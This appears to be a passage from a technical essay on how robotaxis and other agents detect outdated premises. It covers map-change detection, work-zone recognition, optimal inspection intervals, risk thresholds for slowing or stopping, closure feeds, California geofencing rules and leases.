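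Du and colleagues tested their newer system on crosswalk changes from the same dataset. It detected 48.9 percent of the changes, compared with 40.0 percent for the original approach, but correctly identified fewer of the unchanged scenes (66.0 percent, compared with 68.2). The average of the two rates rose from 54.1 to 57.4 percent, which is still close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Much recent work has a network draw an up-to-date map from the sensor data and the old map, instead of reporting whether the old map is still correct. *SceneEdited* (2025) points out that a network can learn to do this without a separate step for detecting changes. A corrected map doesn't by itself show which premise of the current plan has expired, so the software still has to compare the new map with the one the plan was based on.

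At the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, Bateman, Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests with real changes (*Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, 2024). They gave networks a map from 2020 and sensor data from 1,240 scenes recorded in 2023, all in places where the map had changed in between. A network trained on lightly altered maps scored 0.99 out of 1 on simulated changes and 0.86 on the real ones.

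The second score is less impressive when compared with the score for copying the map. A network trained only on perfect maps had learned to ignore the sensors and reproduce whatever map it received, and it scored 0.82 on the same scenes because most of each map was still right. In the examples that Bateman and colleagues show, the better network corrected a moved curb and a new driveway but fell back on the old map where a crew had built new medians or a new road. It did worse on the larger changes, which are the most likely to spoil a route.

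Wild and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the simulated changes and part to the scoring. Their dataset has 697 training scenes in which people edited the maps by hand and kept the changes consistent, for example by moving the neighboring lanes' lines when they removed a lane. When a network was trained on program-generated changes, its accuracy at detecting change differed by 36 points between simulated and real test scenes. Training on the hand-made changes reduced the difference to 3.5 points.

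But a small difference doesn't mean high accuracy. The fully trained network averaged about 65 percent across the types of change, where guessing gives 50. Its maps scored 78.5 out of 100 on elements that had not changed and 14.0 on those that had. The usual overall score, 78.8, doesn't reflect how badly the network handled change.

Programs also produce poor examples because most of their changes don't logically fit the sensor data, according to *M3TR* (2024). In one of Lambert and Hays's real scenes, faint dark strips on the pavement show where a crew removed the old paint, whereas deleting a line from a map leaves no such trace on the street.

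### Recognizing work zones

Crews put out cones, signs and barriers at work zones for drivers to notice, so the car usually has more evidence of a change than a mismatch with its map. It is harder for the car to work out what those markers mean.

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) presents 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 U.S. cities, with 15 types of object labeled. General-purpose detectors, which search an image for whatever a user names, scored at most 4.2 out of 100 at finding these objects. Detectors trained on the dataset reached 30.4, which is still low. Nearly all the images were taken in daytime and good weather, whereas the emergency scenes that have troubled robotaxis were often dark.

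Finding an object also doesn't establish that a lane is closed. Ghosh and colleagues picked images that seemed to show roadwork, but labeled only about 80 percent of them as active work zones. A cone in a parking lot, for example, isn't an active work zone. Software that treated every cone as a closure would raise many false alarms. We can't estimate how many per mile from this dataset, because it leaves out the long ordinary stretches of road where most of them would occur.

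Some signs also change while the car is waiting. In one sequence, a worker holds up a STOP sign, lets a truck pass and then turns the sign to SLOW. A car that read the sign only once would keep waiting after its reason to stop had expired. Vision-language models could in principle explain such a scene, but they described work zones poorly. Training them on the dataset helped, though their descriptions still included objects that weren't there. Adding a specialized detector made these errors less common.

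More recent studies suggest that recognizing the objects is no longer the main obstacle. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models can detect cones and barriers but base their driving decisions on the lane lines and permanent signs familiar from training. This is another partial update. Jiang and colleagues then trained a model on explanations that link each temporary object to a decision. The average error of its predicted path fell by 9.0 percent, and a further stage of training that rewarded consistency reduced it by another 3.0 percent. However, the average distance from the right path doesn't show whether a path is safe, since two paths can both be a meter off when only one of them passes on the wrong side of the cones.

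When temporary and permanent instructions conflict, the temporary ones normally take precedence. The test scenarios in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) include a Chinese street where cones and the old lane markings are both visible and the car should follow the temporary layout. In the American scenario, the car must obey a flagger. But the car also has to know where the temporary rules begin and end. According to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), most earlier systems judge one image at a time and don't distinguish between approaching, entering, driving through and leaving a zone. Halfway along a closed lane, there may be no cone in view, so a single image from there would look like an open road.

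Collecting better data is slow because work zones differ so much from place to place. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded 32 kilometers of driving through one highway construction site and its approaches, by day and by night, using a laser scanner and cameras all around the car. They paired the recordings with a simulator that can switch between the signs and road markings of six regions. Real recordings contributed most to performance, and adding simulated scenes consistently improved it further. When they trained only on real data, the laser scanner gave the best detection at night, since it doesn't depend on daylight. However, it measures shape, so it can't capture the words on a sign.

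### Does a prior map blind the car to change?

Developers disagree about whether driverless cars should carry detailed maps. Critics object to the cost of keeping the maps current and fear that a car will rely on its map over its sensors. Lambert and Hays, who favor using maps, accept that a map treated as fact could lead to "confident but incorrect assumptions". Nuro's results support the critics, since the network reverted to the old map where the road had changed most.

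Maps can improve overall accuracy. In *Unified Map Prior Encoder for Mapping and Planning* (2026), a network that draws the road from sensor data scored 67.4 when maps and satellite images were added, up from 61.5. A map also shows road hidden behind a truck or around the next bend. Finally, a car needs expectations to notice some changes, and a map supplies them. If a crew removes a crosswalk, a car without a map detects only ordinary road, but a map that shows the crosswalk gives the car a reason to look for traces of old paint or a new crossing nearby.

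A map therefore helps most when something has disappeared. Cameras can detect something new, such as a row of cones, without a map, and a stored lane that the planner still treats as open can only hinder planning.

Wild and colleagues' scores suggest how much copying an old map could hurt performance on changed elements. Without any map, their network scored 39.4 across all elements, and it should do about as well on changed elements as on others because it had no old map to copy. With the old map, it scored 14.0 on the changed elements. The comparison is rough because the second score also depended on naming the type of change correctly. A fair test would score both versions on the same changed elements by the same measure, and count missed changes and false alarms separately.

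A car without a map would still have expectations about the road. The models that Jiang and colleagues studied had no stored map, but they followed the old lane lines out of habits learned in training. Such habits are harder to correct than a map because they contain no entry for a single lane that someone could mark as closed.

Several designs keep the map but rely on it less. Lambert and Hays hid the map or the labeled image at random during training, and accuracy on real changes rose from 72.3 to 73.4 percent. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) combines the stored map with what the network drew from the sensors moments earlier, and treats both as fallible. *Mind the Map* (2025) adds a change detector. If it detects no change, the system uses the stored map unchanged, and otherwise it uses the network's new drawing. This keeps an accurate map free of sensor noise, but a single missed change brings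 back the whole outdated map, including parts the network had already corrected.

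## How often to check, and how much doubt should change the plan

A car can compare the map with the road only where its sensors reach. From a city street, its sensors can't detect whether its freeway exit is open, so it has to look that up, and each lookup takes time, money or computing power. The agent therefore has to determine how long it can rely on the last answer and, since the evidence will often be weak, how much doubt should change its plan.

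### How a premise ages

If a premise has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the probability that it is still true at age $t$ is

$$P(\text{still true}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, the probability that a premise still holds is 98 percent after two hours, 79 percent after a day and 19 percent after a week. Because the rate is constant, a premise that has lasted a week is no more likely to expire in the next hour than one the agent verified a minute ago.

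Web pages change roughly as a constant hazard rate predicts. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how a search engine should keep its copies of pages current. They visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. Because they visited each page only once a day, they could not tell how changes were spread within a day.

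A program that checks a page as often as the page changes will still have an outdated copy much of the time. If the page changes at random moments, once a day on average, and the program checks it once a day, the copy is current only 63 percent of the time, because it stays outdated from each change until the next check. Keeping it current 80 percent of the time takes a little over two checks a day.

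### The best interval between checks

Suppose a delivery company's software assumes that a loading dock is open. Each check of the dock costs $c$. If the dock has closed, the company loses $\ell$ per hour in wasted trips until the next check. With a check every $T$ hours, checking costs $c/T$ per hour. The dock closes $\lambda$ times per hour on average, and a closure typically falls about halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours and costs $\ell T/2$. The total cost per hour is approximately

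$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\ell \lambda T}{2}$$

Frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda \ell}}$$

If a check costs 1, the hazard rate is 0.01 per hour and the loss is 50 per hour, the best interval is two hours. Here is how other intervals compare:

| Hours between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Loss from closures per hour | Total |
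|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 |

An interval that is wrong by a factor of two raises the cost by only 25 percent. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the hazard rate, the company would have to misjudge the rate by a factor of four to make that error, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

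The formula comes from work on machines that can fail without anyone noticing. *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures* (Kamins, RAND, 1960) looked for the interval that gave the most readiness for the money. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* derives the square-root rule and notes that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often a shop should reorder stock. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young) derives a similar rule for how often to save a computer job's progress. For a machine that ran for 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save, the best interval was 21 minutes.

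The square-root approximation works when premises seldom expire between checks. *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (Baker, 1990) solves a similar problem exactly. In its example, a machine earns \$1,000 a day, has a 1 percent chance of failing each day, and costs \$100 to inspect and \$5,000 to repair. The best interval between inspections is 4.66 days, and the square-root formula gives 4.47. Inspecting every ten days would lower the profit only from \$906 to \$894 a day. But when an inspection is very expensive compared with what the machine earns before it fails, the best interval can exceed the machine's average life, and the approximation no longer works.

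### When the agent can't check everything

The formula gives each premise its own interval, but an agent may have only a fixed number of checks to divide among many premises. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that checking everything equally often keeps more copies current than giving more checks to those that change most often.

Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once, and a program can make only one check a day. It should check the slower page, because a fresh copy of the fast page will probably be out of date within an hour or two, while a fresh copy of the slow one may last for the rest of the day. In another example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the program can make five checks a day. The best plan checks each of the first four pages between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and never checks the fastest.

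A search engine can tolerate a page that is nearly always out of date, but a robotaxi can stop checking a premise only if it also stops depending on it, for example by avoiding a ramp that opens and closes unpredictably. The best division of checks also depends on what counts as harm. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimized how long copies had been out of date, instead of how many copies were out of date, the page that changed fastest received slightly more checks than the others.

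An agent can make fewer checks by using hints that something has changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) treats each hint as extra time since the last check. Suppose a plan depends on a ramp being open, and four out of five hints that it has closed are false. One hint then multiplies the probability that the ramp is still open by 0.8. If closures that produce no hint occur at a rate of 0.01 per hour, about 22 hours without a check would have the same effect. The agent therefore adds 22 hours to the time since its last check, and rechecks the ramp when the total passes a threshold.

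Hints can be this poor in practice. For one large set of pages, Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that fewer than 20 percent of the change signals from site maps (a website's own lists of its pages) matched a real change, and that fewer than half of the real changes produced a signal. The agent still needs scheduled checks because many changes will come without a hint.

### When the formula fails

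The formula assumes that the loss builds up gradually. That suits the loading dock, but a car that enters a closed ramp may kill someone within seconds. The risk then depends on the probability that the ramp has closed during the check-to-use gap, and earlier checks make no difference. Suppose entering a closed ramp counts as a loss of 1,000, a check counts as a loss of 1, and the hazard rate is 0.01 per hour. Relying on a check that is $a$ hours old then has an expected loss of about $10a$, so a new check is worthwhile once the last one is more than six minutes old. The best time to check is just before the last point at which the car can turn away.

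If the harm is irreversible, a designer may prefer to cap its probability rather than trade it against the cost of checking. *Inspection Policies* does this for a hospital's standby generator, which matters only when the main power fails. It finds the longest interval between tests that keeps the chance of the generator being dead in a power cut below a set limit. If the generator's hazard rate were 0.01 per hour and the limit one in a thousand, the hospital would have to test it about every 12 minutes, which would be a good reason to buy a more reliable one.

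Hazard rates also change. Road crews do much of their work at night, and a storm can flood many roads within an hour. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the number of checks per hour vary over time. When the loss is proportional to how long a failure goes unnoticed, the best checking rate at each moment is proportional to the square root of the current hazard rate. If the rate in the dock example rose sixteenfold at nine in the evening, the best interval would fall from two hours to 30 minutes. But a program that had set a two-hour timer at 8:30 would not check again until 10:30, so it also needs to reset its timers whenever the hazard jumps. It can use the clock to reset them at nightfall, but it needs a weather report to reset them for a storm.

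A check can also be wrong. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in a paper also called *Inspection policies*, consider checks that sometimes miss a failure and sometimes report one that hasn't happened. They found that the agent should wait longest before its first check and then use a shorter, regular interval. The agent knows that the system works at the start, but it is less sure after a check that could have missed a failure. In one of their examples, where checks miss one failure in ten and never raise false alarms, the first interval is 15.1 time units and later ones are 13.4.

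Finally, the formula treats each premise separately, although one event can make many of them expire at once. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that holiday gridlock left many Waymos idling until their batteries died, and that the dead cars then blocked traffic for hours. Each car's plan presumably depended on having enough charge to finish its trip. Fifty cars that run out of charge on different days are each a nuisance, but if they run out in the same traffic jam, they can also block the tow trucks. The average number of failures per car may be the same in both cases, so a schedule based on that average won't account for the difference. A fleet can reduce the problem by rechecking similar premises in every other car when one expires.

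### Thresholds for slowing and stopping

A check may leave the agent unsure. Suppose a car is approaching a lane that is closed with probability $p$, and it can continue, slow down or stop. For illustration, let continuing cost nothing if the lane is open and 1,000 if it is closed. Slowing costs 5 if the lane is open, for the delay and the risk from traffic behind, and 200 if it is closed, because the car has more time to react and any collision is less severe. Stopping costs 50 either way. The expected costs are:

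- **continue:** $1000p$
- **slow:** $5(1-p) + 200p = 5 + 195p$
- **stop:** $50$

Slowing is better than continuing when $5 + 195p < 1000p$, which means $p$ exceeds $5/805$, or about 0.6 percent. Stopping is better than slowing when $p$ exceeds $45/195$, or about 23 percent.

These thresholds can be applied to the car that detected a cone and then a closure sign, on a road where one lane in a thousand is closed:

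| Evidence | Probability of closure | Continue | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | **1** | 5 | 50 |
| One cone | 2% | 20 | **9** | 50 |
| Cone and sign, partly redundant | 17% | 170 | **38** | 50 |
| Cone and sign, independent | 67% | 670 | 136 | **50** |

If the car could only continue or stop, it would stop above 5 percent and otherwise drive on at full speed, so it would ignore the single cone. Being able to slow down lets it respond to evidence about eight times weaker and avoid many unnecessary stops between 5 and 23 percent.

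With a 2 percent chance of closure, 49 out of 50 slowdowns are unnecessary. Slowing all 50 times gives a total loss of 445, made up of 5 for each of the 49 open lanes and 200 for the closed one. Driving on at full speed all 50 times gives a total loss of 1,000. A response can therefore be right even when it is nearly always a false alarm, provided that each false alarm causes only a small loss.

Doctors use a similar rule. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) use the risks and benefits of a test and a treatment to derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

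In medicine, the middle option produces information. Slowing down in a possible work zone, as Waymo's June remedy has its cars do, is most valuable when it also produces information. Asking a human is another middle option, as long as the answer arrives before the car has to commit.

The thresholds are only as reliable as the probability the software calculates. Software that counts repeated frames of the same glare as separate evidence can make a car stop unnecessarily. If an overconfident network gives a 0.1 percent chance of closure to lanes that are actually closed 5 percent of the time, the car will drive on when it should slow down.

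### What stopping costs

The penalty of 50 for a stop is a simplification, because it depends on where the car is. In a fast freeway lane the penalty might be 150, and slowing would then be the better choice up to a 74 percent chance of closure. On an empty side street it might be less than 6, in which case the car should skip slowing and stop as soon as the chance of closure is high enough.

A stop also does more harm the longer it lasts. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection and finally called the police. If the penalty for a stop is 50 for the first five minutes and 10 for every minute after that, a 50-minute stop has a penalty of 500, half the penalty for driving into the closed lane. A stationary car can also harm people who have nothing to do with its trip. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems,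 It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found robotaxis had disrupted emergency responses.

A stopped car also depends on a premise, that the reason for stopping still holds, and it should keep checking that premise. But if the car needed a 23 percent chance of closure to stop, it shouldn't set off again as soon as its estimate drops to 22, because a noisy estimate could make it stop and start repeatedly in front of other drivers. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a lower probability to resume, say 10 percent. While the estimate is between 10 and 23 percent, the stopped car would then stay where it is, even though a fresh calculation would slightly favor driving on.

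### Bold and cautious agents

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a general argument for sticking with decisions: people have limited time to think, and a plan is useful because it settles a question. Someone who has decided to take the freeway can work out where to park without reconsidering the route, and other people can make arrangements that depend on the decision. Someone who reconsidered the plan at every moment would lose both benefits. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) describe an intention as a filter because it rules out new intentions that conflict with it.

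In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how strong this resistance should be. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores by reaching them before they disappear. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted less time thinking. When the world changed fast, the cautious agent did better because it gave up sooner on holes that had disappeared and took advantage of new ones.

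Both agents had a fixed policy that the designer had chosen in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an *adaptive* agent that decides at each step whether reconsidering is worthwhile. They built on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as an action with its own value:

$$\text{value of thinking} = \text{expected improvement in the next action} - \text{cost of the time it takes}$$

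In Tileworld, calculating this exactly would take too long, so the adaptive agent uses a shortcut. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last reconsidered. If its current target is closer than the result, it keeps going, and otherwise it reconsiders. For example, if the average distance is 10 steps and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared, it continues toward a hole 3 steps away but reconsiders if the hole is 8 steps away.

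Schut and Wooldridge ran the three agents on a grid 20 squares wide for 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and made planning take zero, one, two or four time steps. They scored each agent by the share of the available points it collected.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat the other two at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious one did better than the bold one at higher rates. Schut and Wooldridge explain this by the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan in a stable world. But the usual reason for sticking to a plan is that replanning takes time, and here it took none. Perhaps the cautious agent kept turning toward nearer holes as they appeared and wasted the steps it had already taken.

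When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most because it replanned after every move. The adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves. It also abandoned its plans earlier when planning was slow. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while a slow planner is working, so it is better to start replanning sooner.

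These experiments support Bratman's position when the world changes slowly or planning takes a lot of computation, but they count against an agent that never reconsiders before finishing its plan. Bratman did not recommend such an agent, and the design he proposed with David Israel and Martha Pollack has a filter with an override, so that sufficiently important events can reopen a settled question. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which events should trigger the override and how the agent will detect them.

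The Tileworld experiments can't establish how often a robotaxi should check its plan. Schut and Wooldridge's agents could see the whole grid, so checking only required thinking about what they saw, whereas a car often has to spend effort on the observation as well. Schut and Wooldridge also gave the adaptive agent the true rate at which holes appeared, and assumed that this rate stayed the same. A car that misses a closure can also hit a road worker, while an agent that missed a hole lost a few points.

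A robotaxi can check its premises more often than it reconsiders its plan, because checking usually takes much less work. It can look up the state of the ramp every few minutes and compare routes to the airport again only if the ramp has closed. This combines cautious checking of premises with bold commitment to the plan. It also guards against futile retries, a risk that comes with commitment. Wooldridge and colleagues note that agents are inclined to try again when an attempt fails. Trying again makes sense if a slow truck kept the car from merging onto the ramp, but if a crew has closed the ramp, each new attempt will fail, so the car should check the ramp before it retries.

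## Being told: closure feeds, geofence orders and expiry dates

An agent that checks its premises on a schedule spends effort on every check, and most checks find nothing new. With notification, someone else does that work. When a road agency closes a ramp, it can send one message, and every car that receives it can drop the ramp from its route while still miles away. But the car then depends on another party to notice the change, describe it correctly and send the message in time.

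The two methods often mix. A robotaxi company might download a list of reported closures every minute. This is scheduled checking, but the company is checking the list rather than the road, so downloading it more often won't reveal a closure that nobody has reported.

### What notice Waymo had in Phoenix

Notices should have worked best for the Phoenix ramp closures of April 2026, because the construction zones were "pre-planned", as Waymo told NHTSA. Arizona routinely publishes planned freeway closures through AZ511, its traveler information service. Waymo did not report whether it had received notice of these closures.

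A closure notice has to pass through several steps before it changes a car's route. The contractor gives its schedule to the road agency, the agency publishes it, and the company downloads it and matches it to the right ramp on its own map. The routing software then has to avoid the ramp during the right hours, including for cars already on their way. If any step fails, cars can still be routed to the closed ramp.

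Waymo's wording is slight evidence about whether the closure information never arrived or arrived without changing the route. After the April events, Waymo introduced "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Better awareness would help in the first case and better response in the second. The July report adds operational changes that "better identify" planned zones, which suggests that Waymo already had some way of identifying them.

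### The Work Zone Data Exchange

In the United States, the common format for such notices is the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which the federal Department of Transportation developed with road agencies and companies. State transportation departments publish most of the feeds, and some toll authorities, counties and cities publish their own. A record for a night closure might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | How it can mislead a car |
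|---|---|---|
| Road and direction | A freeway, westbound | The ramp may belong to a different road on the car's map |
| Line of coordinates | From the first cone to the last | Someone may have drawn it from the plan, not at the site |
| Start and end | 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. | The crew may start early, finish late or cancel |
| Effect on traffic | Some lanes closed | It doesn't identify which lanes |
| List of lanes (optional) | Right lane closed | The publisher may leave it out |
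| Last update | 2 p.m. yesterday | It doesn't show whether anyone has visited the site |

Publishers can mark times and positions as verified, so software can give a confirmed start more weight than a planned one. But WZDx sets only a format and doesn't require any level of accuracy. A feed could comply fully and still omit half the roadwork in a state, because publishing is voluntary and an agency can list only the work it knows about. An emergency repair appears only after somebody enters it. A freeway lane is about 3.7 meters wide, so a position error of five meters can put a closure in the wrong lane or on an adjacent road.

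### Cones, fire engines and other cars as senders

Equipment at the site can fill some of these gaps. A connected cone or arrow board contains a satellite receiver and a modem, and reports its position when a worker sets it up. The notice then reflects what the crew has done rather than what it planned. The notice can still be wrong if a worker leaves the device switched on in the back of a truck.

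The best measurements of such alerts come from human drivers. Sakhare, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Impact of Queue Trucks with Navigation Alerts Using Connected Vehicle Data*, studied trucks that Indiana parks ahead of traffic queues to warn approaching drivers. The trucks also send alerts to navigation apps. Hard braking was about 80 percent less frequent when a truck was present. But drivers could see the truck as well as receive the alert, so the result doesn't show how much the alert contributed. The comparison also covered only 58 hours of queues without a truck, against 370 with one.

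Fire engines and ambulances can send similar alerts when their crews turn on the emergency lights. Such an alert might have warned the Zoox car in June about the fire scene hidden in smoke, if the engines and the car had used the same service. It would have shown where the engines were, but not where the hoses were.

Cars can also notify one another. Waymo has described a system in which a car that finds a road closed reroutes itself and alerts the rest of the fleet. The cars in Phoenix could not alert the others because they did not recognize the ramp signs.

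### Geofence orders in California

Since July 1, 2026, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders in California have been able to order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* calls the order an *emergency geofencing message*. The sender can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates.

The California DMV's deployment regulation gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area, but sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. A company can therefore comply while one of its cars is still in the area. A car traveling at 30 miles per hour covers a mile in two minutes, so it could also enter the area after the official has sent the order. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) describes requests to direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within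 two minutes, which could be misread as a deadline for the cars.

The company must also answer its emergency telephone line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads. Officials near a car must be able to reach a remote worker through the car's voice link within the same time. That worker must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, one dispatcher's call to Waymo stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rule would prevent such a wait, but a quick answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move.

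The geofencing power doesn't cover planned roadwork. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action", and a ramp closure scheduled weeks ahead doesn't meet that definition. For ordinary changes to the road, the regulation requires companies to have a map-updating process that considers "reliable public information, when appropriate", but it doesn't require them to subscribe to any closure feed.

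The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a geofence. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation, but the Assembly paper notes that these notices carry no specified penalties. A later law, SB 1246, will add civil penalties, for which city attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue from July 1, 2028, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. Neither of the blockages in Austin on March 1 appears to have lasted that long, so a penalty with this threshold would not cover short delays that can matter a great deal to a patient.

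SB 1246 also requires companies to give local dispatchers the location and status of their cars immediately if a failure across a fleet could create a hazard or delay emergency crews. Companies must report their response times every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics, which should eventually show whether the rules have shortened those times.

Texas has put more emphasis on authorizing companies and preparing for emergencies. A state law that took effect on September 1, 2025, requires authorization for commercial driverless service, and Texas DMV's *Chapter 220* (2025) contains the rules for it. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies will also need emergency response plans. A plan can show an officer how to reach the company and move a car, but someone still has to notify the fleet that a particular street is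 on fire.

### How notices fail

Nobody notified Waymo of the traffic break on Interstate 280 in November, and a geofence order might not have helped much. A traffic break may last only a few minutes, and somebody would have had to write the order while controlling traffic. The company would then have had two minutes to act.

A notice can also arrive on time but describe the wrong place. The name of an intersection is easy to send by radio or text, but it doesn't show how far the hoses reach. The company's cars will drive into the scene if it draws the boundary too tightly, and a boundary that is too wide may cut off a hospital entrance.

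Sometimes a closure notice stays in the feed after the road has reopened. A crew might finish at two in the morning while the feed lists the lane as closed until five. Whether software should still trust a feed with many outdated notices depends on how much delay an unnecessary detour causes. If half of the listed closures are already over, a listed ramp still has a 50 percent chance of being closed, which easily justifies a detour of a few minutes. Outdated notices do more harm when they accumulate, because together they can make a whole district appear unreachable.

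Finally, somebody can forge a notice. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on an almost empty street. California's definition allows geofencing messages by "commonly available communication methods" and doesn't specify how to verify the sender. The company and the official could agree on a method in advance, since the company has 30 business days to set up the channel after the official asks to use it. The company must also certify that its cars meet industry standards for defending against false control commands.

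A company could reasonably require stronger proof for a reopening than for a closure, because a forged reopening can send cars toward people working in the road, while a forged closure usually causes some detours. But an attacker could still shut down the service by forging closures across a city, so the company would need to question closures if an unusual number arrived.

### What silence means

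If a car receives no message about a ramp, the ramp may be open. But the crew may not have reported a closure, the feed may have crashed, or the car may have lost its connection.

Suppose one lane in a hundred is closed on a stretch of road, and a working feed lists nine closures out of ten. If the feed is working and doesn't list a lane, the probability that the lane is closed falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If the feed is down, the lack of a listing is no evidence, and the probability stays at 1 percent. The car receives no listing in either case, so it can't tell from that alone which probability applies.

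A *heartbeat* is a message that a sender transmits at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report. A missing heartbeat therefore shows that the sender or the connection has failed, not just that there is no news. A WZDx feed includes the time when the publisher generated it, which can serve as a heartbeat. However, a heartbeat from the agency's server only shows that the server is running. It would continue even if a crew closed a lane and forgot to report it.

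### Leases

Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. The server gives each computer a fixed-term lease on its copy. During the term, the server won't change the file without the approval of every computer that holds a lease on it. If one of them has crashed and doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease runs out and then makes the change.

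A computer that loses contact with the server can keep using its copy until the lease ends, and must then stop. Neither side has to determine why contact was lost. The method requires clocks that run at nearly the same rate, because a computer with a slow clock would keep using its copy after the lease had ended. Gray and Cheriton found that short terms of around ten seconds performed well.

The server can make this promise because it controls changes to the file. A road agency has similar control over its own planned work. It could stop renewing the leases on a lane, wait for the last one to run out, and only then let the crew put out cones. By then no car would hold a valid lease on the lane, even if the agency couldn't reach it. But the agency can't delay a fire or a crash, so for unplanned closures a lease on "lane open" is only a forecast that the lane will stay open until the lease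 expires.

California's geofence orders put an expiry date on the closure itself. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred cars from the area until the agency that had sent the message authorized them to return. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department agreed with commenters that this went beyond the statute. In the final rule, the official sets an initial duration and can extend it.

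The change reverses what happens when a busy official forgets about the order. The draft would have kept cars away from a street that had reopened, which is a false alarm. Under the final rule, the duty to keep cars away ends while firefighters may still be at work, which could lead to a missed change. Because the order can end before the fire is out, a cautious company would keep its cars away until an official or another source confirmed that the street was clear.

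### A ten-minute lease when the feed goes quiet

Suppose a feed issues ten-minute leases on the claim that a freeway lane is open, and renews them every two minutes. A robotaxi on a city street receives a renewal at 9:04, valid until 9:14. The feed then stops transmitting.

At 9:06 the next renewal does not arrive. The lease is still valid, so the car keeps its plan, but its software can start looking for another source. Single messages are often lost, and the ten-minute term lets the car miss several before the lease expires.

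When the lease runs out at 9:14, "lane open" becomes *unknown* rather than false, because nobody has reported a closure. Software that stores only "open" or "closed" has to choose one of them. If it keeps "open", the lease has had no effect. If it switches to "closed", a crashed server will make every car in the fleet leave the freeway at about the same time, and cars already in the lane may try to stop there.

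The car reaches its last turn before the ramp at 9:17, 13 minutes after the last confirmation. With a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, the probability that the lane has closed is about 0.2 percent. Suppose entering a closed lane counts as a loss of 1,000 and a detour as a loss of 5. Staying on the route then has an expected loss of about 2, so the car should continue and watch for signs and cones.

That calculation assumes that the feed is equally likely to stop whether the lane is open or closed. But a storm could both knock out the feed and flood the freeway. If the feed is 20 times as likely to stop when the lane is closed, the probability of a closure rises to about 4 percent and the expected loss to about 42, so the car should take the detour. Which route is better after a lease lapses therefore depends on why feeds usually fail. A car already on the freeway has different options, such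 as slowing down or leaving at the next exit.

### Would public data have prevented the incidents?

The Phoenix ramps are the strongest argument for public data, because a correct notice that reached the routing software in time could have prevented all six events there.

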